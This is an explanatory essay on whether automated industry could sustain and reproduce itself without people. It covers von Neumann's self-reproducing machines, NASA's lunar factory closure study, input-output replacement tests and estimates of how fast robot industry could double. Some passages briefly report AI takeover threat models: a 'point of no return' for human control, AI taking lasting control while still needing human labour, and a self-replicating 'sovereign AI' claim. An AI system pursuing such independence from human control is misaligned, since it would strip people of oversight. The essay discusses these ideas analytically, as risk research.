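# Could industry maintain itself without human oversight, and what would a point of no return be?

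## What would it mean for industry to maintain itself without people?

A self-sufficient industry would be a system of mines, power plants, factories, machines and software that kept itself running without human labour, knowledge or decisions. No such industry exists. In the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians and engineers took up a version of the idea when they began to ask what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. More recently, people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest, because people might lose the ability to steer an industry that no longer needed them. These writers worry about a possible point of no return, after which no action open to people would restore that ability.

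An ordinary automated factory is far from maintaining itself, because it still depends on people for labour, knowledge, demand and permission. Suppose robots do all the welding and assembly in a plant that makes car doors. Someone still repairs the robots, and workers at other firms make and deliver the steel. An engineer knows why one press jams in damp weather. A carmaker buys the doors, and the owner or a safety inspector can close the plant. Reducing one of these dependencies need not reduce the others.

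### Four kinds of dependence

Industry's dependence on human labour is the easiest to see. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee explains why some of that labour tends to survive automation. For most tasks, a cheap, simple robot can do ninety per cent of the work if a person sets the box of parts down next to it, so nobody has much reason to pay for a robot that walks. Other jobs are spread across many places, and someone has to climb the telephone pole or be present at the mine in Chile.

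Knowledge is harder to see because much of it is tacit, meaning that workers use it but have not written it down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain. He suspects the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

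Lee illustrates the role of demand with Starship's small wheeled delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he saw them delivering lunch at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked and the company grew, but they did not become that common. Lee does not claim to know exactly why, but he points to thin margins and the cost of upkeep. Software faces the same constraint. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports a developer's claim to have built the first AI that "earns its existence" and replicates without a human. Even if the claim is entirely true, such an AI still depends on someone paying it.

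Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, but Lee still expects the company to need years to expand the service, partly because it needs regulators' permission. Permission differs from the other three in that people can also take it back. A court or power grid operator can stop a plant that has everything else it needs.

A system can lose one of these dependences and keep the rest. A driverless taxi needs no driver, but it still needs passengers and a licence. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and directs people through earpieces while head-mounted cameras show it the work. Such an AI would need human labour but hardly any human expertise. A mine and a steelworks that traded only with each other could do without outside customers and still employ just as many miners. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*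 (Lodwich, 2016) gives the computer virus as an example of something that persists by copying itself. A virus spreads without anyone's permission, though it runs only on computers that people build and power. Counting the jobs that machines have taken over therefore measures only one of the four dependences.

### Direction without a planner

In an *optimisation-driven* system, parts stay, change or disappear according to how well they score on a measure such as output, cost or profit. Much of the concern about self-sufficient industry assumes that it would be heading somewhere, and an optimisation-driven system can do that without anything steering it. Suppose that every foundry in a country scraps whichever of its furnaces costs most per tonne of iron and copies the cheapest design it can find. After thirty years the country will have cheap furnaces, although nobody planned this nationally,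 and the result would be much the same if a short computer program made each comparison. The managers in such a system have minds and plans, and some of its software may too, but the definition requires only a measure and some process that acts on the scores.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued more generally in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) that purpose belongs to an observer's description of a machine, not to the machine's own organisation. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer expressed a similar idea in the slogan "the Purpose Of a System Is What It Does". *Using Enterprise Models to Explain and Discuss Autopoiesis and Homeostasis* (Bider, Regev and Perjons, 2020) adopts the slogan as a working rule, setting aside a firm's mission statement and looking at its operations. The advice to look at what a system does suits one that nobody designed as a whole,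 but the slogan goes too far if taken literally, since a firm that goes bankrupt did not have bankruptcy as its purpose.

### Automatic, autonomous, self-maintaining, self-sufficient

Engineers and advertisers use "autonomous" loosely. Lodwich writes that the word suggests to customers that they will spend less time monitoring a machine and fixing its faults, though he had also noticed a trend of projects once called autonomous going back to the label "automatic". He borrows a stricter sense from theorists of biology, in which an autonomous system can maintain its own structure in changing surroundings, and he doubts that industry will ever have a motive to build one. This ability does not require a mind, since a sponge has no nervous system but returns to its shape after being squeezed. It also differs from toughness, because a tough object such as a rock cannot repair itself after being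 crushed the way a broken leg heals.

An *automatic* machine, such as a dishwasher, carries out a task without a person working it at each step. An *autonomous* machine, in the everyday sense, also copes with changes around it, as a driverless car does in traffic, but the car cannot replace its own brake pads. A *self-maintaining* system can repair and replace its own worn or broken parts for as long as it has energy and raw materials. A *self-sufficient* system is self-maintaining and needs no human labour, knowledge or decisions. These decisions include both demand, such as buying a car door, and permission, such as licensing a factory. People may still be able to veto a self-sufficient system's operation, even though it does not need their approval.

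Whether a system maintains itself also depends on what is counted as part of it. Lodwich uses the example of a vacuum cleaner. A vacuum cleaner considered alone wears out, but in a system that includes their users, vacuum cleaners persist from one generation to the next because people find them useful and make more of them. Today's industry maintains itself in the same way, with people as part of the system. Nobody has shown that an industrial system without people could maintain itself.

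### If everyone disappeared

Cotra (2026) gives a definition that does leave people out in *Self-sufficient AI*, a blog post from January. She describes a "completely self-sufficient AI population", which includes AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that produces and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population qualifies if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human dropped dead. By "indefinitely" she means until they run into hard physical limits.

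According to Cotra, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings just to avoid powering down. To multiply, they might at first improve their code to fit more copies onto the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power sources for them. Over longer periods, the AIs would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their factories, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra concludes that they would have to discover new science. Her milestone is stricter than self-sufficiency as defined above because it also requires growth. An industry that stayed the same size for centuries with nobody alive would be self-sufficient but would not meet her milestone.

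She credits a similar test to Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain Ethereum. In a post on X, which the news site Coinlive reproduced, Buterin proposed defining artificial general intelligence as an AI powerful enough to continue civilisation independently if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had a robot body to act through. He conceded that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference people sense between a tool that relies on constant human input and "a self-sufficient life form".

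The two tests diverge over the robot body. Buterin grants the AI its body and tests only what it can do, whereas Cotra also requires the machinery to be in place. She gives the case of an AI that could run power plants through robots, in a world where people have kept that work for themselves. If the people all died, the AI might be unable to build robots fast enough to save the grid it runs on, although she allows that it might find some ingenious way out. Her milestone thus depends on deployment as well as capability, and she regards this as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future, one that a test of capability alone would hide. (Cotra puts the milestone at more likely than not within ten years; Lee gives it less than a ten per cent chance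 within twenty.)

Asking what would happen if all people suddenly disappeared tests all four kinds of dependence at once, but it doesn't distinguish a system that needs fifty people from one that needs fifty million, since both would fail. In the debate with Lee, Cotra therefore suggests weaker milestones, such as how many people a given AI population needs and whether those people must be experts or could simply follow instructions. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do occasional tasks and nobody can say how replaceable they are.

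Self-sufficient industry would not need people, but people might still be able to switch it off. The point of no return comes when people can no longer regain control, and this could happen before industry is self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take lasting control of the world while they still relied on people for key physical work.

### Systems that produce themselves

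Biologists had long wanted a principled way to distinguish things that maintain themselves from things that others maintain. Maturana and Varela proposed *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which interact to regenerate the network and mark it off as a distinct unit in space. In a living cell, the standard example, the chemistry builds the membrane and the membrane holds the chemistry together. An *allopoietic* system, by contrast, produces something other than itself. Maturana and Varela's example is a car, whose parts come from processes unrelated to the running of the car. A car factory is also allopoietic, since it makes cars but not its own presses or roof. The theory still invites comparison with industry, and Randall Beer titled his commentary on its founding 1974 paper *A Factory that Makes Itself*.

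An autopoietic system keeps its organisation, the pattern of relations among its processes, constant, while everything else about it may change. The biologists Maturana and Varela observe that such a system can serve as a component of a larger system without any change in its own organisation, as a cow does on a dairy farm. An industry's usefulness to its customers is therefore no evidence against its producing itself. Maturana and Varela held that people could build autopoietic systems at will once they understood them, and left open whether someone had already done so, "although unwittingly".

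People have disputed from the start whether firms qualify. Stafford Beer, who wrote a preface for the book, was sure that they do, along with universities, hospitals and whole countries, because they survive even when their appearance and apparent purpose change completely. On this view, a new law mainly gives an institution something new to adapt to, rather than changing it. Mingers, in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, likewise attributes the idea's appeal to the way organisations keep their identity while their members come and go. Maturana and Varela wrote that they could not agree about human societies, and Varela later excluded social systems. According to Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer*, the main difficulty is that if people are the components of a society, the society has to produce them, but human biology does that.

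The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the difficulty by not counting people as components of a social system. In his theory, the components are communications, which give rise to further communications. A court ruling, for example, refers to earlier rulings and becomes material for later ones, whichever judges are on the bench. Whitaker finds Luhmann's concept of communication vague, circular and in conflict with Maturana and Varela's account of language. Maturana himself insisted that no society exists beyond the individuals who make it up. The dispute continues. Cadenas and Arnold, in *The autopoiesis of social systems and its criticisms*, defend the extension to society. A reply, *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?*, objects that they never make clear which concept of autopoiesis could support it. Another reply, *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems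 Only*, takes an extreme position and treats every organism as a society of its parts.

Studies of what a firm physically consists of are more instructive about industry without people. Bider and colleagues model an imaginary consulting company that constantly renews its staff, clients and tools, and they count this renewal as self-reproduction. But the company does not produce the people it hires. It draws its consultants from a pool of people looking for work, its clients from a pool of organisations in trouble, and many of its tools from outside suppliers. Radosavljevic's *Autopoiesis vs social autopoiesis* applies the six-point test from autopoiesis theory to firms and concludes that they pass, though only as systems in a "communicative space". It also ties their self-production to the living bodies of their employees.

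A firm can therefore be autopoietic in the social sense and still collapse on the day its staff die, so Luhmann's version cannot be used to determine whether a mine could run without miners. The physical version is more relevant, but it may be too strict. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis necessarily involves intrinsic instability as well as self-production. A cell soon falls apart if its processes stop, whereas an owner can shut a rolling mill for a year and then restart it. Industry could probably become self-sufficient without being alive in Maturana and Varela's sense, provided that it made all its own replacement parts, including bearings and chips.

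## What must a production system make for itself in order to survive?

A car factory does not make its own presses, so a self-maintaining industry would need mines, power stations and workshops that together made everything that wears out. Before engineers tried to list what such an industry must contain, people doubted that any machine could make another as complicated as itself. Everyday experience supports the doubt, since a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it turns. There is also a logical argument for it, which is that a machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself, but a description inside the machine must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

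### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann answered both doubts in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture. He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among many simple parts of about a dozen kinds. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* gives a partial list of these parts, which its editor pieced together from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann speak that year. The list includes girders, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds two parts together and another that cuts them apart.

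The machine has a constructor, a copier and a controller. The constructor, A, builds whatever machine a coded description specifies. The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it. The controller, C, first has A build the machine in the description and then has B copy the description. It puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. Von Neumann called these three devices together D. He then inserted a description of D, called I<sub>D</sub>, into D to make a complete machine, E. When E runs, A reads I<sub>D</sub> and builds a new D, B copies I<sub>D</sub>, and C puts the copy into the new D, which makes it a second E.

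There is no endless regress, because I<sub>D</sub> describes only D, the machine before it contained a description. Within E, A follows I<sub>D</sub> as instructions and B copies it as data. Similarly, someone can cook from a recipe and then photocopy it, and the photocopier needs no description of the recipe.

Von Neumann also considered a description that covers both D and another device, F. A machine with this description builds F as well as a copy of itself, much as an industry might make both cars and car factories. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he wanted machines that could do useful tasks besides reproducing. If there is an error in the part of the description that covers F, the offspring still reproduce but make a different product from then on. An error in the part that covers D usually ends the lineage.

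The argument proves that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, and that a machine can make another at least as complicated as itself. Von Neumann thought this was possible only above a certain size, below which machines could make only machines simpler than themselves. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted he had no good estimate.

Von Neumann wrote that by taking the elementary parts for granted, he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives an extreme example of how the choice of parts can make the problem trivial, in which a robot "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Von Neumann's parts are much simpler than that, but his machine still receives them ready-made. He also set aside fuel and energy,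 perhaps intending to add a battery to the list of parts later.

Von Neumann also assumed that parts never wear out, although he knew how much failures matter in large systems. He calculated how reliable nerve cells would have to be if any single error were fatal. Ten billion cells firing ten times a second for sixty years fire about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> times, so the chance of an error at each firing could be no more than about one in 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. He doubted that nerve cells were anything like that reliable, and concluded that organisms survive by noticing errors and working around them. His self-reproducing machine has little ability to do this. In the version he worked out rigorously, on a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states, a machine cannot inspect another machine to find out what states its squares are in. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that this severely limits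 its ability to repair other machines or itself.

### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara addressed much of what von Neumann had left out. Freitas and Gilbreath edited its report, which describes an automated factory that would land on the Moon as a "seed" of 100 tonnes and build more of itself from lunar soil. The seed would need a year to unpack and could then make 100 tonnes of its own components each year. The team chose both figures as trial values. It picked 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed very roughly that much, and because some of the equipment would not work well at a smaller scale.

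The team estimated the mass of each subsystem as follows:

| Subsystem | Work | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | Separates soil into elements and makes reagents | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, grade and refill | 4.4 |
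| Mobile robots | Put up new machinery and repair the old | 4 |
| Central computer | Schedules and controls the work | 2.2 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Put parts together, store them and move them | 2.1–3.2 |
| Transponder network | Tells mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| **Total** | | **63.1–145.6** |

Some of these ranges are very wide. The low figure for fabrication cannot include the computer chip plant, which alone would weigh 7 tonnes according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The team called its numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

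The study's main contribution was its treatment of *closure*, the share of a system's parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply for itself. Matter closure means the factory can mine, refine, shape and assemble everything it is made of. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. Information closure means it can direct all this work. A system with full closure still takes in sunlight and soil, without needing anyone to deliver them.

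Freitas and Merkle write that the team aimed for complete closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. The report discusses versions in which the machinery would not be self-sufficient, because people on Earth would operate the robots remotely or supervise a computer that handles routine work, or because people would live in the factory.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which did not require the factory to copy itself, estimated achievable matter closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers called the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", after the substances a body needs in small amounts but cannot make. These include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are hard to make but light enough to send from Earth.

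To find out what the last few per cent would cost, the team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of finished machinery. For any one element, this *extraction ratio* is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to recover, which the team took to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the team's data, so machinery that is half iron requires about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram for its iron. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. Machinery that is just one per cent copper therefore requires almost 750 kilograms. If the plant extracts every element from the same stream of soil, the scarcest element relative to need sets the ratio for the whole factory.

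The team applied this method to three lists of materials. A list of 84 elements, based on what American industry consumed in the 1970s, gave a ratio of 2,984. A list of 28 elements gave 1,631, and the lunar factory's own design, which used only 18, gave 45. In all three cases, 90 per cent closure required processing only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Freitas and Zachary (1981) conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 per cent and import the rest. These ratios cover only the supply of elements, not the ability to make things from them, such as chips from silicon.

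### Finding the gaps

To find what a design lacked, the team proposed checking whether the factory could assemble all its machines, make all their parts, extract the materials in those parts and mine the minerals that contain them. It would also have to transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything. The designer asks first whether the factory can do each of these things at all (qualitative closure), then whether it can do enough of each (quantitative closure), and then whether it can do each fast enough (throughput closure).

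When the answer is no, the designer adds a machine, allows more time or changes the design. But the factory may not be able to make a new machine's parts either. If the factory needs a grinder to finish its bearings, it also needs a way to make grinding wheels. The designer therefore has to repeat the procedure until no gaps remain, then go through the design again to remove surplus capacity.

This process can go on forever. Suppose that a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and that, on average, making every two kinds requires one new kind. The list grows by 500, then by 250, and so on, levelling off at 2,000. If each kind requires one or more new kinds, the list never ends. The team argued that the list for real industry must end, since the world's existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part and a finite set of machines makes them all. This is a good argument that a closed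 set of machines exists, at least with people to run it. It doesn't show that such a set fits into 100 tonnes, and the report concedes that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" remains unknown.

### Ellery's simpler machines

In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, argues that a self-replicating machine needs nearly 100 per cent closure and can only reach it by using fewer materials, fewer kinds of part and fewer manufacturing processes. He starts from RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts but cannot make its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors, or assemble itself.

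Ellery considers the electric motor the key component. Printers, lathes, drills, pumps, rock crushers and excavators are largely arrangements of motors, he argues, so a printer that could make a complete motor system could make almost any machine. His own prototypes fell well short of this. The first used wires that shorten when heated, but its printed plastic parts rubbed against each other too much. A metal version worked, but the wires heated and cooled so slowly that it turned only about once a second. He then moved to a conventional motor with a core of steel and plastic layers. He had printed the steel for it, but as a single piece with struts that would let stray currents flow through the core. Ellery saw no fundamental obstacle and concluded that self-replicating machines were "within reach", but this was optimistic given that the project had not yet printed a working motor.

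The NASA team put a chip plant in its seed, but Ellery calls such a plant totally infeasible in a self-replicating system, because a modern one costs around ten billion dollars and uses some thirty complex physical and chemical processes. He therefore considers older ways of computing, including mechanical devices, relays and vacuum tubes. His later paper, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), keeps to the principle that closure favours simplicity and common minerals. It states that lunar and asteroid material together would permit full physical closure. It also proposes nuclear fission as the power source, since a reactor can run through the lunar night, although reactors are not simple to build.

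### Raising closure in stages

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), physicist Philip Metzger and three co-authors from NASA's Kennedy Space Center propose starting with equipment that cannot copy itself. The first machines on the Moon would build a cruder second generation from weak alloys, which would make these machines two and a half times as heavy as the originals. Later generations would improve the materials and take over more of the work, until the sixth needed nothing from Earth.

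Under the plan, electronics are the last components the Moon learns to make for itself. Earth first sends complete machines, then boxes of electronics, then only the chips. The Moon makes 90 per cent of its electronics in the third generation, 95 per cent in the fourth, 99 per cent in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. The fourth generation builds the machines that print circuits onto chips, but uses chips from Earth to control them. Control of the robots also shifts gradually, from remote operation by people on Earth to nearly full autonomy.

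In the spreadsheet model, this takes about twenty years and between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth. The result depends heavily on printer speed. Commercial printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, and at that speed a generation of machines might need ten years to build the next, while machines kept breaking down. The main scenarios assume 0.5 kilograms an hour, which the paper describes as a high estimate. Slow printing is a failure of throughput closure because the factory can make every part but may not make replacements before the old parts break.

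Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. They put the percentages for electronics into the model as targets, so the model calculates what would follow from meeting them but gives no evidence that anyone could. Their proposal usefully corrects the picture of a self-copying factory by showing that each site need not be complete, since a single laboratory could supply chips to the entire Moon. Industrial sites on Earth also depend on one another, so closure has to be measured across the whole network of sites and the transport between them.

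### Making enough to replace what wears out

A factory that can make all its own parts may still fall behind on repairs. Economists use an *input-output table* to record what each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its product. These numbers form the system's *input matrix*, which must include wear to show whether the system can maintain itself. If a press stamps 10,000 panels before it becomes scrap, each panel uses up one ten-thousandth of a press.

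Take an imaginary system that makes only machines and energy:

| | To make one machine | To make one unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Energy used up | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the system makes 100 machines and 100 units of energy, it uses up 20 + 30 = 50 machines and 50 + 10 = 60 units of energy. It has 50 machines and 40 units of energy left over.

A single number sums up the whole matrix. There is one mix of products for which the system uses up the same share of each, and here it is about 100 machines to 114 units of energy. Making that mix uses up about 54 machines and 61 units of energy, or 54 per cent of both. This share is the matrix's *largest eigenvalue*, usually written λ (lambda). For the table above, it is the larger solution of

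(0.2 − λ)(0.1 − λ) = 0.3 × 0.5,

which is about 0.54. If λ is below 1, the system can replace everything it uses up and have a surplus. At exactly 1, it can only just replace itself. Above 1, a system that needs all its products must shrink, whatever mix it makes.

Now suppose that dust gets into the bearings and machines wear out almost three times as fast. Making a machine uses up 0.6 machines instead of 0.2, and making a unit of energy uses up 0.8 instead of 0.3, while the energy inputs stay the same. The eigenvalue rises to about 1.03, and no mix of machines and energy can sustain the system. For every 100 machines it makes, the system must make at least 56 units of energy to cover the energy it uses, but if it makes more than 50, it uses up machines faster than it makes them.

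Neither product looks hopeless on its own in this second case, since making a machine directly uses up only 0.6 of a machine. The system still shrinks, even with the best mix of the two products, because machines need energy and producing that energy uses up more machines. The decline would be easy to miss, since the system loses only about 3 per cent of its size in each round of production and would take some 23 rounds to halve.

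Von Neumann developed a more general version of this test in a 1930s model of economic growth, separately from his work on the self-reproducing machine. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes a system of technologies that turn goods into other goods, where everything used in one period must come from the period before. The model gives the largest factor by which all the goods can grow together. The system expands if the factor is above 1 and contracts if it is below 1. In the simple case where each product has one method of production and each round uses up all its inputs, the factor is 1/λ, which is about 1.85 in the first example and 0.97 in the second. Estimating it for a real economy also requires knowing how much equipment is used without being used up.

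The test assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, which ignores the savings from building larger plants. It also uses averages, so a system would pass even if all its machines happened to break in the same winter.

### One missing part

Closure figures usually measure mass. The NASA report expresses dependence on outside supply as the *Tukey ratio*, the mass of imported supplies divided by the mass of everything the system needs to replicate. A system with a ratio of 1 per cent has 99 per cent closure, but it may still import every chip and bearing in the factory, because vitamin parts are imported for being light and hard to make.

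If the system cannot make an essential part, it can run only until its spares run out. The time this takes in years is the number in stock divided by the number used each year. A factory that makes every essential part except one kind of bearing, and has 1,000 of those bearings and wears out 200 a year, can run for five years. Raising closure from 99 to 99.9 per cent by making more of the other parts would not extend that time. If several essential parts are missing, the one that runs out first sets the limit.

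Growth uses up the stock sooner. If the same factory doubles in size every year, it needs 200 bearings in the first year, 400 in the second and 800 in the third, and runs out halfway through the third. When Metzger and colleagues removed local chip-making from their model, the weight of chips that Earth had to send also grew exponentially, and within a few decades even these tiny objects would become too expensive to launch.

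Von Neumann's growth model leads to a harsher result because it has no stockpile to draw on. De Martino and colleagues specify that every good must have at least one process that produces it. If no process makes bearings, the only plan that balances is to shut down every process that uses them. If all of industry depends on bearings, directly or through its suppliers, everything must shut down.

### Substitution and redesign

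Few parts may be essential. A factory that runs short of bearings can run its machines more slowly, recondition worn bearings or take them from less important equipment. Given time, its designers can find another way to do the job. The NASA study supports this view, since designing with fewer chemical elements sharply reduced how much soil its factory would have to process. Ellery's motors use coils of wire instead of permanent magnets, which need elements that are too scarce on the Moon.

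A factory also doesn't need to make everything. Von Neumann's constructor could build any machine its parts allowed, but a critic quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls this universality "absurdly overkill" if the aim is only self-replication. A self-sufficient industry would need to make only the machines it used, and its designers could choose machines that were easy to make.

De Martino and colleagues studied large production networks with random inputs and outputs. A network with fewer technologies than goods contracted however it was run, while one with more technologies than goods could expand. Each additional technology helped less once there were already many. Random networks are a poor model of industry, but the result gives some theoretical support to the intuition that a system with several ways to make each thing is harder to stop.

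Even so, a substitute usually takes more resources than the part it replaces, or the designers would have chosen it in the first place. A system that can make the redesigned part must still produce enough to cover the extra inputs. Metzger's crude alloys give a sense of how large that extra can be. Suppose that the machines in the first example above also became two and a half times as heavy, and that making one used two and a half times as much of both inputs. The eigenvalue would rise from 0.54 to 0.94. The system would survive with hardly any surplus, and at 2.8 times the original inputs it would shrink.

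Replacing a part that is hard to make can also create a new gap. Vacuum tubes may be easier to make than chips, but the NASA team estimated that its seed needed about 272 billion bits of computer memory. That is 34 gigabytes, which is ordinary for chips but impractical with vacuum tubes. Ellery acknowledges that giving up a chip plant means giving up present-day computers and software. A factory directed by people might manage without them, but if software has replaced the people, removing the chips also removes whatever was running the factory. Simplification therefore seems more promising for motors and alloys than for the computers of an industry without people.

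Someone also has to redesign the parts that the system can't make. In both the NASA and Metzger proposals, people on Earth supply the knowledge, so human engineers can step in when a part proves impossible to make on the Moon. A self-sufficient system would have to detect the shortage, design a substitute, test it and build the equipment to produce it, all before the spares ran out. Suppose it had enough bearings for five years at the current rate of use, and a redesign took three years to develop and one to put into production. The substitute would arrive in time. If the system were doubling every year, however, the bearings would run out eighteen months before the substitute was ready.

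## How fast could automated industry reproduce itself?

The imaginary system of machines and energy in the last section could grow by up to 85 per cent in each round of production, but the example didn't specify how long a round takes. It also left out workers, and in real industry a shortage of workers limits growth. A workshop with 100 lathes and 100 machinists gains little from buying another 100 lathes. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

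If robots could run factory machines, industry could make its own workforce, and each year's output could go into more machines and more robots to run them. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that such an economy could grow without inventing anything. In standard economic theory, rich countries need new ideas to keep growing, but the theory assumes that nobody can manufacture workers.

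### From directing workers to replacing them

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this growth to come in three stages, which they set out in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. At first, AI systems direct human labourers, watching them through phone cameras and advising each one. Robots then replace the labourers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines take over the work, because smaller things are quicker to build.

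Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, three from running ordinary firms like the best, and two from office workers who move to manual jobs. These multiply to twelve, which they round down. But the best firms may be ahead partly because they employ the best workers, in which case the estimate counts some of the gain twice. The former office workers would also need machines to work with. Binder estimates a much smaller gain from better management. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, he reports that a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more from its inputs than an average one, and he assumes AI could close only a third of the spread between plants.

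For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the robots and other machinery would take to double in number. One method compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital was worth. (The note has "billion" instead of "trillion", which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) Better direction by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four. After allowing for other costs, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

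Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes it, and a robot population that doubled every few months would need new factories just as often. Including the cost of those factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight, and elsewhere in the note they put the first doublings at "a few years".

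They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper, until the number of machines doubles in days or weeks. They base this limit on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. But a rat eats complicated molecules that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's machine receives its parts ready-made. A mine and chip plant would have to do far more of the work themselves.

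### Calculating the growth rate

Binder uses much more detailed data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series published in 2026. He converts the growth factor of von Neumann's model into a yearly rate, the *von Neumann growth rate*, assuming that the system reinvests everything it makes. To do this, he separates what production uses up, such as iron ore, from equipment it keeps in use for years, such as a furnace.

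With only one product, the calculation fits on a line:

g = (1 − a − d) / k

Here g is the growth rate, a is the amount of product used up in making one unit, d is the amount needed to replace worn equipment, and k is the equipment required per unit of yearly output. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, leaving 40 cents for expansion. If a dollar of yearly output requires 80 cents of equipment, the system grows at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 a year. Since growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.4 years.

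For the American economy, a, d and k become tables with a row and a column for each of 398 sectors. Binder solves for the mix of output that lets all the sectors grow together at the fastest possible rate. The flows between sectors come from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, the latest detailed set. Other official statistics give each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out, typically 10 to 20 per cent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 per cent for buildings. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power plants, which industry needs but does not own.

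He then replaces the workers with computing power, which each sector buys in proportion to its wage bill, and with robots for the physical jobs. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of four full-time employees because it runs almost continuously. A $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130 workers, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be a hundred times too high or too low.

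The following table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| | Plants run as they do now | Full use of existing shifts | Round-the-clock shifts | Every hour of the week, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Industry pays for robots and computing | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mines and wells need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
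| New equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could work all night but cutting tools would still wear out. He estimates consumption using a standard model of how much people choose to save. In a simpler case in the later essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, somewhat faster than the table's 2.2 years, which also accounts for costlier mining and delays.

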